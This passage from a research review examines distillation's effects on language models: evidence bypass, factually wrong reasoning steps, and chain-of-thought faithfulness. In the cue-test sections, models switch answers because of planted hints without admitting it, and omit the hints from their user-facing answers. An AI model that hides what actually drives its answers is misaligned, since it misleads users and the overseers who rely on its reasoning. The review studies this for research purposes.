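| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Copied teacher traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

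In this comparison, whenever the student became more accurate on the original papers, it scored worse on every measure of how it used the evidence. A developer who tested only on the original papers would have seen accuracy improve steadily and chosen on-policy distillation.

Each version answers a different set of questions correctly, so the bypass rates have different denominators. This doesn't explain the rise, because bypass also rose as a share of all the questions, from about 10% in the untrained student to about 19% after on-policy distillation.

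On-policy distillation lowered accuracy when Xu and colleagues changed or deleted the evidence that determined the answer, but the student had not simply become sensitive to any change in the text. When they paraphrased the key evidence without changing its meaning, distillation still raised accuracy, from 48.7% to 51.9%. Most of the gain also survived when they inserted irrelevant paragraphs. In all three other settings, which used PeerQA, a student with 1.7 billion parameters, or both, distillation also raised accuracy on the original papers and lowered it on the edited ones.

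Sensible scepticism about documents is a weak defence of the student. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), models trained to follow instructions often rejected an unsupported false statement and fell back on what they already knew, but they followed the falsehood at least 88% of the time when a coherent passage backed it up. The edited papers are coherent, and the questions ask what a particular paper found, so the paper is the authority on the answer. The test prompt also told students to use only the document and to decline if the evidence was missing. Scepticism can't explain why the trained student declined less often when the evidence had been removed. Xu and colleagues do warn against treating obedience to a document as a virtue in general, since real documents can be false.

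### What the student already believed

Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favoured each original answer when given only the question, and sorted the questions into four equal groups by the strength of that preference. On-policy distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest. Training therefore increased bypass most on the questions that the student could most easily have answered from memory.

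Each question in the training data appeared with only one paper, so the loss did not favor using the paper over relying on memory, as with the income and postcode students. On a new paper, a student that ignores the text has to guess, but if it was trained on a lot of scientific writing, it will often guess correctly.

Other work suggests that training can strengthen such guesses. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model on questions it could already answer made it rely more on memory and less on the text it was given.

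In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to continue from whatever the student has written. If the student starts with a wrong result, the teacher's most natural continuation may be to build on it rather than correct it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found signs of this in mathematics. When they trained a student only on problems it often got wrong, its accuracy fell in all eight set-ups they counted, even though its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The sizes of these drops are unreliable, because the main test had only 30 problems and three runs of one set-up changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 percentage points.

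This can't be the whole explanation for evidence bypass, because bypass also rose, from 20.1% to 29.6%, when the student copied traces that the teacher had written from start to finish. In those traces, the teacher never had to continue from the student's mistakes.

### Showing the teacher the evidence

Xu and colleagues then changed one part of the on-policy training at a time. The largest improvement came from telling the teacher, but not the student, which passage determined the answer.

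| Training of Qwen3-4B (QASPER) | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Teacher told which paragraphs matter | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 68.2% |
| Teacher shown the critical passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |
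| Forward KL, temperature 2 | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% | 66.4% |

When the teacher was given the critical passage, the student did better than the untrained one on every measure in the table, so answers can improve without the student relying less on the evidence. The result suggests that the standard teacher often failed to find the relevant passage in a long paper and so gave poor guidance. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the teacher itself bypasses the evidence, so the student may have learned to do this partly from the teacher.

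Answer-conditioned rationales did harm because they let the teacher use the answer, which the student wouldn't have. Here the teacher is only told which passage in the paper is critical, and the student can read that passage too. But people have to mark the critical passage in every training document.

In the forward KL row, the two models swap roles in the loss, which then penalises the student for giving a low probability to tokens the teacher gives a high one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL spreads the student's probability over more tokens, while reverse KL concentrates it on fewer. In Xu's experiment, forward KL at the higher of two temperatures, which flattens both models' probabilities, reduced bypass, but the accuracy gain on the original papers disappeared.

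### Training on paired documents

When each question comes with only one paper, a student can do well in training without using the paper. Xu and colleagues therefore turned their test into a training method, Evidence-Paired On-Policy Distillation. Each training question appears with two versions of a paper that support different answers. Making the second version still takes marked evidence, because the researchers have to know which fact to edit. The student responds to each version and receives the usual on-policy correction, and a second loss rewards it for preferring the right answer in each case:

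$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \max\Big(0,\; m - s(a^b \mid q, D^b) + s(a^{1-b} \mid q, D^b)\Big)$$

*D*⁰ and *D*¹ are the two versions, *a*⁰ and *a*¹ are the answers they support, and *s* is the average log probability the student gives to an answer's tokens. The margin *m* is 0.20. The loss reaches zero only when, for each version, *s* is at least *m* higher for the answer it supports than for the other answer.

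A student that ignores the document can't do this. Suppose the answers are single tokens, and the student gives the old answer a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.3 whichever version it reads. The old answer leads by log 0.6 − log 0.3, or about 0.69. That gives no loss on the original version, but a loss of 0.20 + 0.69 = 0.89 on the edited one. Making the two answers equally likely would only reduce the total loss to 0.40, with 0.20 on each version.

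| Training of Qwen3-4B (QASPER) | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Paired documents, on-policy correction only | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 62.3% |
| Paired documents, answers only | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

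The full method kept 85% of the gain in accuracy on the original papers and recovered 66% of the accuracy that standard on-policy distillation had lost on the edited ones. Across both datasets and both student sizes, it kept 80% to 85% of the gain and recovered 54% to 66% of the loss. Where the student's original preference was strongest, bypass fell from 49% to 35%.

Without the second loss, paired documents lowered bypass but did not improve accuracy on the edited papers. The student had stopped giving the old answer but had not learned to find the new one. A low bypass rate therefore does not by itself show that a student uses the evidence.

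The repair is only partial, since the repaired student is still worse than the untrained one on every measure of how it uses evidence. It is also worse than the student trained on ordinary answers alone, which had a bypass rate of 23.7% and got 43.8% of the edited papers right, though that student was 1.7 points less accurate on the original papers. Answer-only training did slightly worse on the edited papers with paired documents than without them, which counts against the idea that pairing by itself teaches a student to read. The results support the full method as an improvement on standard on-policy distillation, but not as the best way to train a student to follow its evidence.

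### Are the written steps true?

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the steps a student model writes are factually correct, whereas Xu and colleagues tested whether evidence changes the answer. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 chains of thought that the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, wrote while answering questions from US medical licensing exams. They then tested the student on 1,273 new four-option questions.

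Training raised the student's main accuracy score from 74.7% to 84.1%. This score counts the student's most common answer across 64 attempts at each question. After training, the student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

For the audit, the researchers took one chain per question and split it into steps. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and consider only whether the medical content was wrong. Excluding steps it was uncertain about, the judge flagged as wrong 30.6% of the untrained student's steps, 50.3% of the trained student's and 17.3% of the teacher's. After training, the student wrote fewer steps per question, but more of them were flagged, about 3.2 compared with 2.4 before.

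Two clinicians independently labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Both found the fewest errors in the teacher's steps and the most in the trained student's. By their labels, the student's error rate rose by 13.0 and 12.9 percentage points after training, compared with 16.1 for the judge when averaged by question. The clinicians agreed on 81.6% of the steps, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

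Filtering for correct answers doesn't remove the problem. On the 784 questions that both versions of the student answered correctly, training raised the share of flagged steps from 22.1% to 37.5%. A chain can wrongly rule out one diagnosis and still reach the correct one, perhaps because a later step makes up for the mistake or the mistake concerns an option that was wrong anyway.

Jiang and colleagues also found that training turned 159 questions from wrong to right in the vote, and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the runner-up, so a modest shift in how often the student chose each option was enough to change the winner, without the student having to learn the medicine behind it. The vote also magnifies the gain. When the student answered each question in a sample of 500 only once, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.4%.

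### Which students and subjects it affects

The researchers repeated the audit with other students, using 500 medical questions and one answer per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged steps before | Flagged steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
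| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students also deteriorated, but less. Mistral, the weakest student at the start, was the only one whose steps seemed to improve. That improvement is doubtful because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, Mistral's error rate would be about 57% both before and after training.

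Outside medicine, the pattern is weaker or absent. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy hardly moved (92.4% to 92.6%), while the share of flagged steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The teacher's own rate was 8.8%, higher than the student's before training, so the student may have copied some of the decline. On a test of school science, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. The share of flagged steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6%, but it rose by about one point when averaged by question, so there is no clear change.

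Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk arises when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge. This fits the teacher's low error rate, since the student can't have copied most of its mistakes from a teacher that made few. But they drew this conclusion from a handful of cases that differ in several ways at once. Nobody has yet varied how tightly the answer constrains the explanation while holding the student and the subject fixed.

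### What each study measured

| | Is the reason true? | Does the evidence support it? | Did it move the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Not measured | Yes, by checking each claim against the paper | For the evidence in the paper, but not for the written steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, by judging each step | Not measured | Only roughly, for the chain as a whole |

Xu edited the papers so that the answer each one supports is false about the real paper, which separates whether an answer is true from whether the document supports it. The bypass rate concerns the document's influence on the answer. A student could pass the test by reading the new figure in the edited paper and giving the answer it supports, even if the student's written explanation played no part.

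Jiang and colleagues cut the medical chains short after each step and measured the probability of the answer the student eventually gave. Before the student had written anything, this probability was 0.75 in the untrained version and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained student also settled on its answer slightly later. If anything, training made the chains influence the answer more, even though their steps became less accurate. A test that only measured reliance on the chain would have counted this as an improvement. Cutting a chain short can't show which of its claims affected the answer, so we don't know whether the false steps did.

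### Automated judges, small students and a single recipe

The medical result relies heavily on a model as judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that such judges often mistake surface features for quality, which could skew the result if training changed the student's style. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite the untrained student's steps as flowing prose and the trained student's steps as a numbered outline, keeping the content. The judge still flagged 26.1% of the untrained student's steps and 47.7% of the trained student's. Hiding the correct answer from the judge gave 28.8% and 46.2%, but it weakened the finding that training does the most damage to the steps where a student proposes diagnoses.

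Two smaller judge models also found increases but left 52% to 76% of the steps undecided. If every undecided step were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so those judges add little evidence. The estimated size of the effect depends on Kimi-K2.6, and the clinicians provide the best independent support for its direction.

A judge's warnings are also more likely to be right when faults are more common. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. By the same arithmetic, over 90% would be right if 30% did, which is closer to the rate in the audit. Random mistakes by a judge would also tend to shrink a difference between two students rather than create one.

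Xu and colleagues used a judge only to check whether the paper supported each claim. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias it when a document contradicts that knowledge. Human experts who checked a separate sample also found more unsupported claims after on-policy distillation, though the increase was 9.8 points rather than the judge's 12.8.

Both studies used fairly small students. Xu's had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the larger one lost more accuracy on the edited papers in one dataset and less in the other. Jiang's largest had 32 billion, far below the largest current models. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) provides some evidence on size from twelve open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a flawed argument into each model's reasoning. A model passed if the argument changed its reasoning or answer, its outputs stayed consistent,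 and it openly justified any change of position. The models failed on 49.7% of outputs. Larger models were not reliably better, and how a model had been trained mattered more than its size. The test measures consistency and causal influence rather than truth, so it can't show whether the medical problem would disappear in a large enough student.

The training method matters. Showing the teacher the critical passage reversed Xu's result, and answer-conditioned rationales account for part of the increase in errors that Jiang and colleagues found. They trained each student only once, but a Qwen3-8B student that learned from a weaker teacher also got worse, with 41.1% of its steps flagged. In *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to teacher tokens that the student was unlikely to write itself. They report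 more stable reasoning and 62.6% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 58.0% for ordinary copying.

Copying explanations can also improve the reasons. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle by rewarding correct answers alone. After training, the reasoning influenced the answer less on 19 of them. When they fine-tuned the model on a small set of good reasoning traces before this training, its reasoning influenced its answers more, and another model could recover the answer from the reasoning more often. They didn't measure whether each step was true. In many of these puzzles, though, the steps compute the answer, so a false step is likely to produce a wrong answer. That link is weaker on a medical exam, where a student can misstate several facts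 and still pick the right option.

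## Do student models rely on the reasoning they write?

After training, the medical student model in the study by Jiang and colleagues seemed to rely slightly more on its chains of thought, although more of their steps were false. Other experiments also suggest that student models use what they write, sometimes heavily, but a chain of thought can influence an answer without giving the real reason for it.

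### Does writing change the answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight open models. Three were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests using example answers and human feedback. Two had also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The other three were students that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. All the questions were multiple choice, and most came from datasets on which chains of thought had helped earlier models only slightly.

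The researchers compared each model's answers before and after it wrote a chain of thought. The distilled students changed their answers 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained ones.

To find out where in the text the change happened, they split each chain into steps and asked for an answer after every step. Each time, they recorded the probability of the answer the model would eventually give:

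$$c_i = \frac{P(a_f \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i)}{\sum_{o} P(o \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i)}$$

Here *q* is the question, *r*₁ to *rᵢ* are the first *i* steps, *a*_f is the final answer and *o* runs over the options. The values from *c*₀ to the last step form a confidence trajectory. If a model ends on option B and its confidence in B was already 0.90 before the first step, the written steps had little effect on its answer. If that confidence instead rose from 0.20 to 0.95, the model arrived at B while writing the steps.

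The instruction-tuned models mostly had flat trajectories, except on hard science questions. The students' trajectories climbed, often jumping at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the jump as evidence that the students needed the whole chain. But the last step often states the conclusion, which a model can copy regardless of how much the earlier steps contributed.

The figure of 65% also overstates how often the students changed their minds, because many of them had no real answer to start with. A random guess among five options would differ from an unrelated final answer 80% of the time. Before writing, the two smaller students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored at or near chance on every dataset. Four of the eight models had 32 billion parameters, and one of each kind from that group makes a better comparison:

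| Correct answers before and after writing | Instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5) | Reinforcement-trained (QwQ) | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, five options | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| Law school test, reading | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| Law school test, arguments | 85% → 83% | 86% → 92% | 79% → 85% |
| Law school test, analytical puzzles | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
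| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

Without writing any reasoning, the distilled model scored 19% on common sense, which is no better than guessing, but 86% on the reading questions. It probably knew many of the common-sense answers but couldn't produce them when made to skip the reasoning that DeepSeek had trained it to write first. On the other four tests it behaved much like QwQ. Both models gained little from writing on the reading questions and a great deal on the analytical puzzles, where QwQ must have changed at least 53% of its answers, more than twice the average for its group. This fits the earlier argument that a model has to use its text when a task is too hard to do without it. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the kind of task seems to matter more than whether the model learned to reason by distillation.

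### Influence and explanation

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted two familiar cues in the prompts, a Stanford professor's opinion and a hint in the metadata. When a model switched to the option a cue suggested, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether its chain of thought gave the cue as the reason. The rates below are adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance, and each range covers common-sense and science questions.

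| Models | Admitted the professor's opinion | Admitted the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (three) | 1–11% | 0–1% |
| Reinforcement-trained (two) | 40–42% | 33–72% |
| Distilled, 7 and 8 billion parameters | 34–51% | 0–7% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 33–43% | 17–41% |

The students admitted to following the professor about as often as the reinforcement-trained models did, but the smaller students almost never admitted to using the metadata. The professor's opinion came with the question "What do you think?", while nothing in the prompt asked about the metadata. The students may have learned from R1 to discuss what a user says without learning to report whatever affects their answers. The table can't show how much distillation contributed, because the instruction-tuned models aren't the students' pre-distillation versions.

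The researchers then looked at how the models' confidence changed as they wrote in these cases. They expected confidence to be high from the start if a cue had settled the answer. The reinforcement-trained models did start with high confidence, even when their chains of thought explicitly acknowledged the cue. The two smaller students often started with low confidence in the suggested answer and became more confident as they wrote, without mentioning the cue.

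Suppose a loan model's decision to refuse is fixed as soon as it reads the postcode, and it then writes "The applicant lives in postcode B, so I refuse." This text explains the decision but didn't influence it. A second model reads the same postcode and writes a one-sided account of the applicant's debts, which tips it towards refusing. That account leaves out the postcode's role, since the model would have written a kinder one had the applicant lived in postcode A. Tests that edit the rationale would score the second model higher, even though the first model's rationale gives the applicant the true reason.

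The evidence that the students behaved like the second model is suggestive but incomplete. The smaller students did so badly when asked to answer immediately that their confidence would probably have started low with or without a cue. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so it could have influenced the final answer directly. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis, which changes the rationale and the prompt separately, could settle this for the distilled students.

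### Cue tests on more models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He gave them 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. He scored 10,276 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to the number of parameters each model uses per token.

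These results are only weak evidence about distillation, because Young doesn't list any of the models as distilled. Four of them had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say who wrote the fine-tuning text. Those four acknowledged hints between 56.9% and 81.0% of the time, well within the range of the other eight. R1, the teacher of Lewis-Lim's students, acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, far more often than the students did, but Young's hints were more explicit, and neither study gave R1 and its students the same test.

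The measured rate also depends a good deal on the judge. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Under this method, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, which moved it from seventh place to first.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in the chain of thought and, separately, in the final answer shown to the user. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. R1 mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer 23.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so 93.0% of the time and never mentioned a hint in its answer. The exact figures are doubtful, because the search counted words such as "consistent" and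 "evaluation", which also appear in ordinary reasoning. A large gap would still matter wherever a company hides the chain of thought, because customers then see only the answer, as do developers who train students on the model's output.

### How the training format affects the match

The students in Lewis-Lim's study all learned to reason before answering. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) compared formats in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*. They trained 7-billion-parameter copies of Llama 2 on rationales from GPT-3.5 for 27 difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives simulatability scores, in points, with two language models as simulators.

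| Source of the rationales | ChatGPT as simulator | GPT-4 as simulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Student trained on rationale, then answer | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Student trained on full chains and on bare answers | 36.2 | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| Student trained on rationales and answers as separate tasks | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.25 |

The separate-task student, trained with the method of Hsieh and colleagues, generates its explanation and its answer in separate runs. Its explanations barely helped predict its answers, and they didn't help at all when GPT-4 was the simulator.

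Dai and colleagues call their measure LAS, but their formula calculates the gain in accuracy without adjusting for leakage. This could account for the whole difference between the two formats. Suppose that, for both students, explanations that leak the answer raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 points and the rest lower it by 10. If 90.6% of the first student's explanations leak and 26.5% of the second's do, their raw scores would be 35.3 and 3.25, as in the table, but their adjusted scores would both be 15.

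The 35.3 figure is weak evidence that the rationale-first student explains its decisions, because a worked solution usually contains its result. The 3.25 figure is more informative, because this leakage can't explain it. If someone asks such a student to explain an answer, the explanation often won't even point to that answer.

Rationale-first students have this problem too, though less often. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained students in almost the same way, then used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to judge whether each rationale supported the answer that followed it. On average, the two models accepted 86.8% of the teacher's rationales and 74.2% of the student's. GPT-4 accepted 67.9% of the student's rationales, and ChatGPT accepted 80.5%. This only measures whether the rationale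 and the answer agree, so a student that picked its answers first and then wrote good arguments for them would still score 100%.

A further experiment by Dai and colleagues shows that these students did use the rationales they wrote, which sometimes made their answers worse. On 61 reasoning tasks outside the training data, the rationale-first student answered each question immediately, then again after writing a rationale. The second answer was right for only 47.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and for 20.3% of those it had first got wrong. A student trained on answers alone got 33.2% correct on these tasks, compared with 28.7% for the rationale-first student. A student can learn to rely on rationales without learning to write ones good enough to help.

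### Which sentences come from the teacher?

If a student's answers depend partly on its text, it matters where the text comes from. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced each sentence a student wrote on new problems by comparing three models: the teacher, the original student before distillation, and the distilled student. They gave each model everything that came before the sentence and calculated how likely it was to write it. For a sentence *s* with *n* tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

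$$p(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid \text{everything before } t_k)\right)$$

A sentence counts as "shared" if all three scores are within 0.1 of each other. Otherwise the researchers compare the teacher with the original student. If one scores higher by more than a threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2, the sentence is attributed to that model. If neither does, it is usually a sentence that both would have written occasionally and that distillation made more likely, which they call "boosted". Some invented scores show the difference:

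| Type of sentence | Original student | Teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Teacher | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Boosted | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Liu and colleagues applied this method to three distilled models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate science. Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average, so the students kept writing like their teachers on problems they hadn't trained on. As a check, they ran the method on a student of R1 but treated GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher, and teacher sentences became the rarest type.

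Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student restates the problem and plans its work, and they were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences included more checking and changes of direction than shared sentences, which mostly carried out the next step. In the two smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation seems to strengthen some of a student's unhelpful behaviors as well as its helpful ones.

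Easier problems might lead to both more teacher sentences and more correct answers, so the link between the two doesn't show that the sentences produced the answers. Liu and colleagues tested the link by choosing training data with as many teacher sentences as possible. In one set-up, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 58.7%, compared with 56.2% for randomly chosen data. But choosing the longest responses gave 57.9%, so length could account for most of the gain.

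The method also doesn't show whether a sentence is true of the student. It would probably classify the postcode student's "I decide on income" as a teacher sentence, because the teacher writes it every time and the original student would have had little reason to. That classification would be correct, even though the sentence is false about the student.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They then had both models read 128 of the teacher's traces and measured how much attention each sentence received from later parts of the text. They counted only the attention heads (the components that draw on earlier text) that concentrate on a few sentences. Earlier work had found that such sentences, often plans or second thoughts, strongly influence the rest of a trace.

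| Agreement between teacher and student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all sentences, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ranking of all sentences, general knowledge | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences, general knowledge | 0.23 | 0.31 |

A ranking score of 1 means the two models put the sentences in the same order. The overlap is the number of sentences on both top-five lists divided by the number on at least one list, so a rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the lists shared about 2.9 sentences instead of 2.5. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences, but most of the agreement existed before distillation, perhaps because a sentence that sets out a plan is important to any reader. They also didn't train a comparison student on another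 model's traces, so part of the small increase may come from practice with long mathematical text in general. Both models were reading the teacher's text, so the result doesn't show what the student attends to when it writes its own.

### How deep does a borrowed style go?

A student can also lose ability by adopting another model's way of reasoning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to show a trait, such as concern for animal welfare. The training data came in two versions of the same GPT-4.1 responses, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and the other by Qwen. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the trait more strongly but also lowered Qwen's scores on graduate science questions more. Using a stronger teacher didn't remove this drop, which suggests that the drop depends on how close the text is to what the student would write itself.

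Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the damage is shallow. Researchers trained several models on another model's replies to everyday requests. Some became much worse at mathematics, but their scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. A little further training on everyday replies that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematical performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the test. Starting the student's solution with a few words in its old style also helped. The students had evidently kept their mathematical ability but were bad at using it in an unfamiliar style.

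This is indirect evidence that students rely on what they write. If a student worked out its mathematical answers independently of its text, changing the text's style shouldn't have made those answers worse. The result also shows that a student can adopt a teacher's style without losing its own way of solving problems.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also distinguishes the form of reasoning from its function. A little fine-tuning on form alone was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the layout, and the reasoning itself improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. The paper predicts that larger models would need even less of this fine-tuning, but it didn't test any.

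Long chains of thought may change a student more deeply than everyday replies. The students that recovered quickly had been trained on ordinary chat, whereas DeepSeek's students learned from a far larger set of long chains of thought and became much better at mathematics rather than worse. Even in the chat experiments, a 70-billion-parameter student recovered only part of its ability when the researchers had retrained all of its parameters instead of making a small adjustment.

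## Does a model explain its decisions better than another model could?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces the idea with the example of hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour. If a student model has this kind of access, its own explanations could include information that is missing from the ones it copies from its teacher. Otherwise, another model that has seen enough of the student's decisions could explain them just as well.

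A correct self-report isn't proof that a model has information about itself that other models lack. After writing a sentence, a model can often report correctly whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence usually reports a high temperature whatever the setting was, and that a different model reading the same sentence guesses the temperature equally well. The first model was probably inferring the temperature from the text, as any reader could.

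### Training two models on the same facts

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the test that most later studies use:

1. Record how model A answers many prompts, and fine-tune A to answer questions about those answers, such as what the second character would be or whether the number would be even.
2. Fine-tune model B on the same number of examples about A.
3. Ask both models about A's answers to new kinds of prompt, without letting them write a chain of thought.

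Both models have learned from the same kind of evidence about A, so A has a privileged advantage if it predicts itself better than B does:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{Acc}(A \text{ predicts } A) - \text{Acc}(B \text{ predicts } A)$$

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude, which changed how it behaved. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour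 21.7% of the time, even though this extra training included no questions about itself.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story, any better than always guessing the most common answer would.

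The advantage also disappeared on the task most like explaining a decision, which was to predict whether a hint, or a user asking "Are you sure?", would change a model's answer. On one such task, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later papers accurately cite different parts of this study as evidence for and against privileged access.

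*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data may be hard for each other to predict, so A could predict itself better than B can without introspecting. Swapping the roles, as Binder and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem. In the 2025 paper's experiment, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, though it calls the overall evidence mixed.

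### Facts about a model's internal workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured facts about a target model's internal workings as well as its outputs, then trained several explainer models to state those facts. The target stayed frozen, so when a model "explains itself" in this study, a fine-tuned copy is describing the original.

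The first kind of fact is what an internal pattern stands for, such as "city names" for one that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The researchers trained the explainer to describe a pattern fed to it in place of a word. The table gives results with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The first score is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the description matched a reference. The second score is for descriptions of whole internal states, which the explainers hadn't been trained on. It measures how well each description predicts where the state's pattern is active, as a correlation times 100.

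| Explainer | Match with reference | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, better set-up | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer: reuse the description of the most similar training pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

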